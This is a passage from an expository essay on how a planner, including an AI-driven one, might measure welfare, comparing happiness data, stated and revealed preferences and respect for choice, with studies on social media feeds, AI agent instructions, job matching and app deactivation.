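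The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life, partly to cover the kinds of things on Sen's and Nussbaum's lists. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within each scenario, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this to 41%. The aspects other than happiness that best explained choices were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

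These choices were hypothetical, and asking both questions may have encouraged people to give different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. A later study by Benjamin and the same co-authors, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), looked at real decisions. It surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to train. The ranking would affect their careers, they had spent months on it, and the matching system gave them a reason to rank truthfully. Their rankings depended more on a programme's prestige and how well it suited a partner, and less on their social life, than their predictions of happiness did. Their predictions of life satisfaction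 matched their rankings more closely.

Bad predictions can't explain these gaps, because the researchers compared each person's choices with that person's own predictions. Someone who thinks only happiness matters could still say that the students were wrong to care so much about prestige. It is harder to say that people were wrong to care about purpose, or about a partner who has to live in the same city. Some of the things people gave up happiness for are on many lists of objective goods, so the studies are a bigger problem for a planner that aims only at happiness than for one that aims at well-being more broadly.

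### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a similar point with a thought experiment in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She could feel as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. If they are right, a planner that maximised good feelings would leave out something that matters. A planner that relied on life-satisfaction scores would miss the problem too, since the woman in the tank might rate her life 10 out of 10.

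People may also refuse simply because they prefer the life they know. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and close to half of them chose to stay. But in a more recent poll by Blue Rose Research, reported in Koenfucius's *Rule by AI* (2026), two-thirds of respondents rejected a carefree life like that of a well-kept pet, in which AI would make nearly all the decisions. A hedonist can reply that these people are mistaken about what would be good for them. Nozick's example is no objection to a capabilities account of well-being, since the woman in the tank can do almost nothing.

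### What the scores can miss

Adding up life-satisfaction scores assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same, and that a point means the same for everyone. The Treasury's guidance acknowledges both assumptions. Suppose one couple answer 4 and 8, while another couple both answer 5. The first couple average 6 and the second 5. But if the step from 4 to 5 is worth five times as much as each later step, the second couple are better off on average. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that stretching the scale in such ways can reverse many published comparisons between groups.

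People may also use the scale differently. If two tenants benefit equally from a new boiler, but one's rating rises from 6 to 7 and the other's from 5 to 8, the Treasury's method values the boiler at £13,000 a year for the first and £39,000 for the second. Such differences may average out in a large trial that assigns people at random. They are a bigger problem when the planner compares regions or age groups that use the scale differently.

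Scores can also rise without anyone's life improving. The economist Angus Deaton found that when the polling company Gallup asked Americans about politics just before asking them to rate their lives, their ratings fell by about 0.6 points. Dropping the political questions raised the scores again. At the Treasury's price, a 0.6-point rise would count as a benefit of £7,800 per person per year. A clinic could similarly raise its scores by surveying patients straight after a friendly farewell, and officials could improve the figures even more easily through their choice of measure.

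Some benefits barely affect life satisfaction scores. The Treasury warns that the scores are unlikely to reflect a small improvement in road safety, and that they do a poor job of capturing the value people place on things they never use. Americans who were sorry about the Exxon Valdez spill probably did not rate their own lives much lower because of it. For such goods, a planner would still have to ask people what they want.

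### Well-being by people's own values

In 2015, the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed a compromise they called pragmatic subjectivism. They think governments should promote well-being but judge it by the values of the people they serve, even if some other theory of well-being is true. Suppose philosophers proved that only pleasure matters. Under pragmatic subjectivism, a government should still not trade away a religious community's traditions for more pleasure if the community's members think their lives go better with the traditions.

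This differs from following preferences, because people want many things that have little to do with what they value in their own lives. A man may value his health and friendships and still spend every evening on his phone. The planner would follow what people value, and could use happiness surveys to the extent that people value happiness. This also helps with the case of the medical students, since the planner could count prestige if they still valued it on reflection.

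Sen's widows are a harder case for this view. If a widow has come to believe that a good woman asks for nothing, that belief may be among her deepest values, and a government that deferred to it would be deferring to the effects of her deprivation. But a government that overrode her values would need to be confident that it knew better, and governments have often been wrong about that. The compromise seems most reasonable where people have had real alternatives to compare.

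### Agreed norms in place of preferences

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, also have doubts about preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the field's dominant approach as "preferentist". Researchers who take this approach model people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, treat maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality, and try to make AI systems satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

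One objection to following preferences is that they are not basic. People construct them from reasons and values, often on the spot, and may have no settled way to trade one value against another. A woman who has to choose between caring for her father and taking a job abroad may have no existing ranking of the two for an AI system to discover. Her preferences may also change, or differ between work and home, which makes it unclear which ones the system should match. When many people are involved, the sum of their reported preferences may not track their welfare or what they could accept as right.

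Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards suited to its social role, and they want the people it affects to negotiate and agree on those standards. They do not propose a measure of well-being to replace preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the norms of a good assistant. If a user asked it to help her deceive her tenants, it could refuse without first working out whether her gain outweighed their loss.

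Negotiating norms for an assistant avoids having to fit everyone's values into a single function, but somebody still has to decide who takes part and what happens if the participants disagree. The preferences they bring will also include those of people who have learned to ask for little. And such norms don't determine how a planner should divide a budget between hospitals and schools.

### Vegetables for households that don't want them

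A city that follows the well-being measure would order 800 vegetable boxes and 200 boxes of ready meals. At least 200 households would then get vegetables against their informed preferences. The city would have to tell them that it knows what is good for them better than they do.

The city would need good evidence for that, and life satisfaction might not provide it. In the Chilean survey, the standard deviation of life satisfaction was 2.14 points. If answers in the city varied as much, a comparison of 500 people who got vegetables with 500 who got ready meals would have a margin of error of about 0.27 points. It would usually miss a true gain of 0.1 points, which the Treasury would value at £1,300 a year per person. The city could measure blood pressure or vitamin levels more precisely, but it would then be assuming that health matters more than the hour a tired parent saves by not cooking.

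A planner that cared about capabilities would want every household to be able to eat well, so instead of sending the same 800 boxes, it might spend some of the money on stoves and cooking lessons and let people choose their box. Under Haybron and Tiberius's approach, the city would ask the 200 households what they care about. It would send vegetables to those that value their health above convenience and let those that would rather spend the hour with their children keep their ready meals.

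## The case for respecting preferences whatever they show about welfare

In many countries, a competent adult can refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and doctors must comply even if they are sure she will die without it. They must comply because the decision is hers, whether or not they believe the refusal is good for her.

Some economists and philosophers think a planner is usually in the same position as the doctors. They object to paternalism (overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good) even when it makes the person better off. In their view, the planner may inform people, argue with them and stop them from harming others, but must still follow a person's choice when evidence shows that it is bad for that person.

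People can make decisions through words as well as actions, so this view doesn't favour revealed preferences over stated ones. A doctor must respect a patient's signed refusal of treatment because it is an instruction, but usually nobody has to act on a survey answer, because the respondent was only giving an opinion.

Unlike Hayek's argument, this view doesn't depend on how little the planner knows. In a 2019 Econlib post, Sarah Skwire did not rule out that computers might one day be able to plan an economy, but she thought the more important question was whether using them that way would be moral.

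### More opportunity rather than less

Sugden wants economists to advise the people concerned, and he thinks one recommendation serves all of them: each person should have more opportunity rather than less.

Economists usually defend free trade between people by pointing out that it satisfies their preferences. This defence fails if the preferences are inconsistent, and Sugden doubts that there is always an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences could be used instead. In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) offers a standard that doesn't assume consistent preferences. Roughly, an economic system meets it if each person can get whatever she wants and is able to pay for, on terms that others will accept.

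Suppose Tom will pay 10p to swap an apple for a pear, 10p to swap the pear for a plum, and 10p to swap the plum for an apple. After three swaps he has an apple again and is 30p poorer. A planner that wanted to satisfy Tom's preferences could not tell which fruit to give him. On Sugden's criterion, all that matters is that Tom was free to make each swap, and he is responsible for the swaps he made. Competition also protects him a little, since a trader who charges 10p will lose Tom's business to one who charges 5p. This is less reassuring when Tom stands to lose more than pennies, for example if he keeps moving his pension in and out of shares.

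Sugden later proved that a market passes a strong version of the test if each good has a single price and supply matches demand. In very large economies, only such markets pass.

Van Emmerick and Dold argue in *Opportunity, not Welfare* that legal scholars face a similar problem. Many judge legal rules by how well the rules satisfy people's preferences, but those preferences may depend on the rules. In the coffee-mug experiment, students who owned a mug valued it more. A law that decides who owns something can therefore change the values that economists would use to assess the law.

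The criterion gives clear advice only when one set of options includes every option in the other. If the city added soup to its food boxes but dropped ready meals, some households would gain an option they wanted and others would lose one. One proposed extension would allow a reform only if people could keep what they had already chosen, so the city could add soup but not drop ready meals.

More options can also make a person worse off. Robbers have a reason to threaten a shopkeeper who can open her safe, so she may be better off with a time lock she can't override. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient. It draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Having more options doesn't guarantee that they will feel this way.

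### Agreeing to the rules

The economist James Buchanan also started from people's right to decide. His premise was that individuals are the only ultimate source of value and are entitled to choose the institutions they live under. Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, concludes from this that an institution is legitimate only if the people who live under it voluntarily agree to it. Buchanan did not claim that people always know best, an argument he called the epistemic defence of individualism. As Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) explains, he accepted that people often make choices that look irrational.

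Buchanan modelled this on trade. If two people swap apples for oranges without force or fraud, an observer can infer that both expected to gain, without measuring either person's welfare. In 1962 Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock applied this reasoning to politics and wrote that "the only test for the presence of mutual gains is agreement".

People seldom agree unanimously on a particular policy, because they can see who will lose from it. Buchanan thought they could more easily agree on rules, since they don't know whether later decisions will favor them. A household that can't tell whether it will be rich or poor in twenty years has a reason to prefer tax rules that it would accept either way. People can also agree to rules that restrict their choices, and Buchanan considered these rules just as legitimate as a free market. Brooks (2012) finds a tension in this view between accepting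 whatever a fair procedure produces and the classical liberal's commitment to individual freedom.

The economist Viktor Vanberg calls Buchanan's approach choice individualism and, in *Two kinds of political economy* (2025), contrasts it with the utility individualism of welfare economics. A utility individualist judges an arrangement by how well it satisfies each person's preferences, while a choice individualist judges it by whether the people concerned chose it. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, whose work Christoph Vanberg discusses in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, defines normative individualism in terms of preference satisfaction. Suppose a planner correctly predicts that a household would pick ready meals and delivers them without asking. A utility individualist may see nothing wrong, but a choice individualist would object that the household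 never decided.

Almost nobody has ever had the chance to accept or reject the constitution they live under. Buchanan's benchmark was "conceptual agreement", which covers rules that people could agree to. But a planner that works out what people would agree to is again guessing at their preferences, and can be as wrong as one that guesses what they would want if they were better informed. Requiring actual agreement avoids the guessing but lets anyone who gains from the existing rules block a change.

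### A monument or a meal

A right to decide does not by itself give a person a claim to other people's help. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes objective standards for comparing people's claims from subjective ones, which rely only on the preferences of those affected. He rejects the subjective standard's implication that a man who would give up decent food to build a monument to his god has a stronger claim to help with the monument than with food.

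A planner that measured claims by the strength of people's wants would also reward people for wanting things intensely. If it had £1,000 and two people needed food, it might give all the money to the one who also strongly wanted to build a monument. Yet Scanlon found the reasons for the objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. It would be circular, for example, to call food urgent because others ought to provide it, and then say they ought to provide it because it is urgent.

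Defenders of choice can accept much of this. The planner could decide how much to give people based on need, then let them choose how to spend it. It could give each of the two people £500 because they both need food, and let one of them spend it on stone for his monument. This becomes harder to defend if he comes back a month later, thinner, and asks for another £500, because if the planner keeps paying, other people are funding the monument. The planner could offer him meals instead, which he would be free to refuse.

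### Two readers and one book

A planner also can't respect every preference, because people have preferences about each other's lives. Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He argued that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would like your walls to be white. A minimally liberal society should give at least two people the final say over at least one such matter each. His proof combines this requirement with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher.

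In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the subject of a 1960 obscenity trial in London. Prude thinks nobody should read the novel, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more amused if Prude had to.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
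| Worst | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle puts it higher. With > for "ranks above", the result is a cycle:

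Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads > Lewd reads

Whatever the planner does with the book, another option ranks higher. So no rule can guarantee both men's rights and follow the Pareto principle for every set of preferences people might have. Sen proved that the same conflict can arise over any two private matters. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to people who rate an AI model's answers to a political question, and finds that respecting each rater's personal sphere can conflict with what all the raters prefer.

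*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) observes that the choices in Sen's example are not independent, because at most one of the two men can read the book. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a version with independent choices. Alice and Bob are neighbours who hate each other. Alice likes blue and hates red, and Bob likes green and hates yellow, but each cares more about the other having to live with a hated colour than about their own house. If they choose freely, Alice paints her house blue and Bob paints his green, though both would prefer hers to be red and his yellow.

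Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) object that Sen misdescribes rights. On their account, a right lets a person choose among permitted actions but doesn't give him control over how society ranks outcomes. Prude may leave the book shut and Lewd may open it, and the outcome depends on what both do. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* adds that only a dictator could have full control over outcomes. Treating rights this way removes the cycle, since nobody has to rank the outcomes for society. But free choice still ends with Lewd reading the book, when both men would prefer that Prude read it.

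The two men could avoid that result by making a deal. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Pedro Schwartz, writing for Econlib in 2015, suggests that if Lewd owned the book, he could sell it to Prude, who would lock it away and get his favourite outcome. A sale is easy to enforce, but Prude would be tempted to break a promise to read the book, so somebody would have to watch him read it. Most liberals don't want a planner to treat people's private lives that way.

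Another solution is to give less weight to meddling preferences. Julian Blau proved that the paradox arises only when people have preferences about other people's affairs. Sen hoped people would learn to respect each other's personal choices, and concluded that the Pareto principle sometimes has to give way to liberty. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a related result, but they kept the Pareto principle and rejected any notion of fairness that conflicts with it, including liberal rights.

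A planner that respects people's authority to decide has good reason to side with Sen. Prude is entitled to decide what he reads himself, but not what Lewd reads. The planner still needs to know which matters each person has authority over, and it can't work that out from their preferences. Buchanan would leave this to a constitution that everyone accepts. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) finds that rights agreed this way can produce a similar paradox, but that it should be rare and cause small losses if the constitution protects the right actions.

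### Children, addicts and people with few options

Few people think a toddler's choices bind anyone. Defenders of choice therefore need a test of competence, and it can't be whether the person chooses well, because then only good choices would count. In England, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands what it involves, under a test the courts set in 1985. But judges have overridden teenagers who refused life-saving treatment, so when the stakes are that high, courts do consider whether the choice is good for the child.

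Addicts usually understand what they are doing, so such a test would let their choices stand. But a reluctant gambler wants both to bet and to stop himself from betting. In Britain he can bar himself from every licensed gambling website for up to five years. Buchanan's approach supports this, because the gambler chose the restriction himself. Sugden's criterion fits less well, since the gambler is asking for fewer opportunities. If he begs the company to let him back in after a week, someone has to decide which choice counts. Holding him to the earlier one is easier to defend if he knew when he signed up that he would probably change his mind.

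When people have only bad options, respecting their choice may not be enough. If a man takes a dangerous job because his family would otherwise go hungry, a planner that bans the job leaves him with a worse option. But his acceptance doesn't justify the conditions that left him with those two options. Sugden's criterion favours adding better ones, such as a safer job at the same wage, but doesn't determine how much other people should pay for them. An objective standard of urgency like Scanlon's would give his family's need for food more weight than other people's wish for luxuries.

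### One decision for everyone

A city has to make one decision for everyone about how clean its river will be, so it can't respect every resident's choice. Buchanan therefore looks for a decision rule that people would accept in advance. He and Tullock thought each person would weigh two drawbacks in deciding how many votes to require. Requiring few makes it easier for other people to impose something harmful on her, while requiring many makes bargaining take longer and causes useful projects to fail.

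Suppose a household expects these yearly costs under three voting rules.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Harmful decisions | Bargaining and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | £60 | £10 | £70 |
| 75 | £25 | £20 | £45 |
| 100 | £0 | £90 | £90 |

The household would choose the rule that requires 75 votes, although it knows it will sometimes lose. Buchanan saw nothing special about a simple majority. He thought a majority vote binds the minority only if people accepted majority rule beforehand, and that they might accept different rules for different kinds of decision.

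If every household expected similar costs, they could all agree on the rule. A factory owner who knows he will pollute the river would insist on a rule that required all 100 votes, so people have to choose the rule before they know too much about their own interests. Everyone benefits from the work of designing it, so each person has a reason to leave that work to others. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan wanted constitutions to take account of self-interest in government, but they thought citizens would do this work only if they felt a moral duty to.

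### Either box, in any numbers

A city that takes this view would offer both boxes and deliver whatever the households ordered. It would start with 400 vegetable boxes and 600 boxes of ready meals. If only 100 households wanted vegetables the next month, it would order 100. The 200 households that regretted taking ready meals could switch, but the city would not switch for them. It also wouldn't treat the 700 survey answers in favour of vegetables as orders, unless the households had known their answers would count as orders.

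The city could print the results of its well-being study on the order form. If it made vegetables the default, households would still be free to swap, but the default would work partly because some of them would not get round to swapping. Asking every household to tick one of the two boxes would fit this position better. The city would ignore any household's wish for its neighbours to eat more vegetables.

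If the supplier would deliver only one kind of box, the 600 households that prefer ready meals could outvote the other 400. Their vote would settle the matter only if the households had accepted majority rule for decisions like this. The city could avoid the problem by giving each household a voucher to spend on either kind of food.

Suppose instead that an AI system could predict each household's choice with 99% accuracy. If the city delivered boxes based on these predictions, 1,000 households wouldn't have to fill in a form, but about ten would get the wrong food. The city could do this if the households had agreed to it and could send a box back. Without their agreement, it would be taking the decision away from all of them, including the 990 or so who got the food they would have chosen.

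## Whether choices or statements are the better guide to welfare

A planner that only wants to respect people's decisions needs to know which choices and statements count as decisions, but not which of the two is the better guide to welfare. Under all the other positions, the planner uses preferences as evidence of welfare to some extent, so it needs to know how good that evidence is.

The natural test is to find people who choose one thing and say they want another. Researchers could give some of them what they chose and others what they asked for, and see who ends up better off. But the measure of "better off", called a benchmark, can determine the result in advance. If the city judged each food box by what households picked the following month, choices would probably appear to be the better guide, because people tend to repeat their choices. Judging the boxes by a questionnaire would favor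 statements in the same way.

### Tweets that people didn't want more of

Many social media feeds rank posts by how users are likely to engage with them. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether a user would reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with users' own opinions.

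The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

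| | Algorithm's tweets compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to political opponents in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, but they liked its selection slightly better overall. Engagement and users' stated preferences therefore conflicted mostly over politics.

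Milli and colleagues then made each user a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted more of. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed and left readers happier. It also contained less partisan content, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own party and about as many on their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer increased readers' exposure to their own side. That rule adds a judgement about hostility that the users had not made.

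A feed made of tweets users say they want will naturally do well when judged by what users say they want, so only the other measures can count in its favour. A hedonist would point out that its readers were happier. A defender of choices could reply that Twitter let users switch to the chronological feed, and that in Twitter's own tests people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Someone who thinks citizens ought to hear from their opponents might also prefer the algorithm's feed, even with its angry tweets.

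### Follows, likes and replies

A later study of X suggests that much depends on which choices an algorithm learns from. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and worked out which posts the algorithm had promoted. They then scored how closely each user's ranking of the values matched the ranking implied by the posts, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

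Posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. Posts the algorithm promoted scored −0.15. The researchers also looked at what users did in the next 24 hours.

| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
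| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of engagements, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this explanation directly, and the engagements they could label came from just 149 people. X has also changed its algorithm. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that X's former head of product said the company now favours posts by friends when it predicts replies, and that this greatly reduced the number of infuriating posts people see.

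Following an account, reposting and replying are all choices. A planner that learned from follows and reposts would come fairly close to what people say they value, while one that learned from replies would not. Someone can want to answer a post without wanting more posts like it. For feeds, the difference between deliberate and reactive behaviour may matter more than the difference between choices and statements.

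A defender of choices could reject this study's benchmark, a questionnaire about values, because people state their values for life as a whole. A woman who values tolerance may have good reasons to read what intolerant politicians are saying. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) nevertheless proposes using people's priorities among such values to rank their feeds. Epstein's team has made a browser extension that does this, but Epstein warns in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that it could produce feeds that only echo people's tastes.

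### Feeds designed for other people

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and counted how often they engaged with each. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had engaged with both about equally.

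In interviews, 20 of them arranged posts into a feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by engagement did, and were about as politically mixed. This is only weak evidence against the one-sidedness that appeared on Twitter, because the participants were designing a feed for somebody else, in front of a researcher, from a politically balanced pool of posts.

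The study also can't show how common the gap between choices and statements is. Kim and colleagues left out four people who had no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap. Their test for a gap was easy to meet, since a person could qualify by engaging with a low-quality post after giving that type of post one coin, when the average for eight posts was only 1.25 coins.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a much larger field test, in which William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the latest posts first. The third gave less room to toxic posts and to users who post extremely often, and more to constructive discussion, without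 following individual users' choices or statements.

The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. So a planner can stop following clicks without reducing people's enjoyment, at least on a site whose users lean left. But the researchers decided what counted as toxic, so their result is most useful to a planner that aims at enjoyment and is willing to use its own judgement about how to produce it.

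### Instructions for an AI agent

Someone who delegates a decision to an AI agent can describe what she wants or show the agent her past choices. Descriptions tend to leave things out. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a very long layover she never thought to rule out.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested both methods on 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with real money at stake, and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Later they chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers checked how many of these choices each agent predicted correctly. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time.

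| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

An agent given a person's past choices was nine percentage points more accurate than one given no information about them, and an agent given the person's own prompt was six points more accurate. Two well-chosen past choices did as well as the average prompt. AI-written prompts did about as well as the choices themselves, so words could carry nearly all the information, but people found it hard to write such prompts. Past choices worked better for 46% of people and prompts for 28%, with no difference for the rest. When people had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did little better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

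The researchers judged agents against what people chose in the second round, which favours an agent that has seen their earlier choices. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, implies that she should choose the same way both times, but many people don't. An agent that has seen her choices may learn to copy the reversal. An agent prompted to "go for the highest average payout" would pick the 80% chance of $45, and the researchers would count that as an error.

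Ellis and Huang found that past choices had the largest advantage among people who often reversed themselves in this way. If such reversals are mistakes, the agent that copied them served those people worse despite scoring higher, but if they express a reasonable liking for certainty, the agent served those people well. The 74% would be the same either way, so we can't tell from it which agent was better for anyone's welfare. A defender of informed preferences would want to explain the reversal to the woman and ask whether she stood by it.

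An agent that knows both a person's choices and their statements also needs a way to weigh them. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the person's prompt 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from how the companies train their models. If so, developers are already deciding, perhaps unintentionally, how much weight to give statements relative to choices.

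### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

France's public employment service asks job seekers what occupation, pay, hours and travel they want, and matches vacancies to their answers. It could instead show them the jobs they are most likely to get. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ranked vacancies by each person's stated criteria and found that the one with the best hiring odds came 2,027th on average.

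The researchers worked with the service to email 102,314 job seekers in 2022, of whom 18,947 took part, and 150,000 in 2023, of whom 30,973 took part. Each participant saw ten vacancies from a randomly assigned ranking method. In the 2022 trial, the most popular method kept the half of the vacancies with the best hiring odds and ranked those by the person's criteria. People clicked on its vacancies about 15% more often than on vacancies ranked by criteria alone, and rated them more highly. In the 2023 trial, the researchers added one system that predicted applications and another that combined information on criteria, applications and hires. Both led to about twice as many applications as ranking by criteria did.

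An application shows that a person thinks a job is worth applying for, but not how much she would gain from it. Bied and colleagues therefore use a model in which the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to

p × −ln(1 − a)

Here a is the probability that she applies, p is the probability that she gets the job if she applies, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term −ln(1 − a) rises slightly faster than a. In the model, when people are more likely to apply for a job, those who apply would also gain more from getting it.

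| | Chance she applies (a) | Chance she then gets it (p) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10% | 2% | 0.0021 |
| Job B | 5% | 6% | 0.0031 |

A planner that ranked these two hypothetical jobs by applications would show her job A first, but job B is worth more to her because she has a better chance of getting it. The system that combined all three kinds of information came close to the best possible list by this index.

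The index still infers what a job is worth to people from whether they apply for it. This assumes that they can judge how much they would like the job and how likely they are to get it. Someone who thinks welfare is happiness would want to know whether the people who found jobs were glad to have them a year later. The trials were far too small to show this, since the first led to only three hires.

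The scores were not a fair test of statements either, because the employment service, not the job seeker, decided how much each criterion counted. Occupation and skills made up two-thirds of the score, distance a tenth and pay less than 7%. A father who cared most about getting home by six could state how far he was willing to travel, but not that distance mattered more to him than occupation.

The model also treats each job seeker separately. If the service sent 500 people the same vacancy, each might be right to apply, although only one could get the job.

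### Apps that people would pay to get rid of

A choice can be sensible given what everyone else is doing and still be part of a pattern that leaves people worse off. In a 2023 paper, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three co-authors asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks. On average, active users wanted $59 if other students stayed on the app, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

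A planner that looked only at individual choices would conclude that TikTok was worth $59 a month to each user, even though the same users would, on average, prefer that it didn't exist. Someone who quits TikTok on her own misses what her friends are talking about, but she would miss less if they all quit too.

Both figures come from offers that students could accept or refuse, so the conflict is between choices from different sets of options, not between choices and statements. In everyday life nobody can choose for everyone to leave a platform, so a planner can learn what people think of that option only by describing it or offering it. The students may have doubted that the researchers could get everyone to leave, in which case hypothetical bias could affect the $28 more than the $59.

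This is less of a problem for consumer sovereignty than it may seem, because its defenders can say that the planner should offer the missing option and then follow what people choose. Buchanan's approach would also support a rule that the users agreed on together. But users disagree, even though the average user would pay to be rid of either TikTok or Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users were worse off because TikTok existed, and that 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because Instagram existed. If all the active users in the sample voted on whether to keep each app, they might abolish TikTok and keep Instagram.

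### A month without Facebook

These payments show what students wanted, but not whether they would have been happier. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested that in a 2020 study. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of those who would accept $102 or less and paid them to deactivate. The study is unusually helpful because it includes several possible benchmarks.

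| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| Payment the median user wanted for four weeks off | $100 |
| Well-being, by survey | Up 0.09 standard deviations |
| Knowledge of the news | Down |
| Use of Facebook some weeks later | Down by more than a fifth |
| The users' own verdict | About 80% said the break was good for them |

The median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, but people were slightly better off without it according to the well-being survey. The Treasury's method allows a rough comparison. If the survey gain of 0.09 standard deviations were in life satisfaction, and answers varied as much as in the Chilean survey, it would be about 0.19 points. At £13,000 per point per year, four weeks of that gain would be worth about £190. Facebook's value is therefore positive by one measure and negative by the other, and the amounts differ too. Someone who counts knowledge as an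 objective good would also count the news people missed as a loss from giving up Facebook.

The users themselves seem to have favoured the break, but they had just received money for taking it, and the study left out the people most attached to Facebook. Those who took the break still wanted nearly as much money to take another one. They may have been giving in to a habit they regretted, or the small gain in happiness may not have been worth what they missed.

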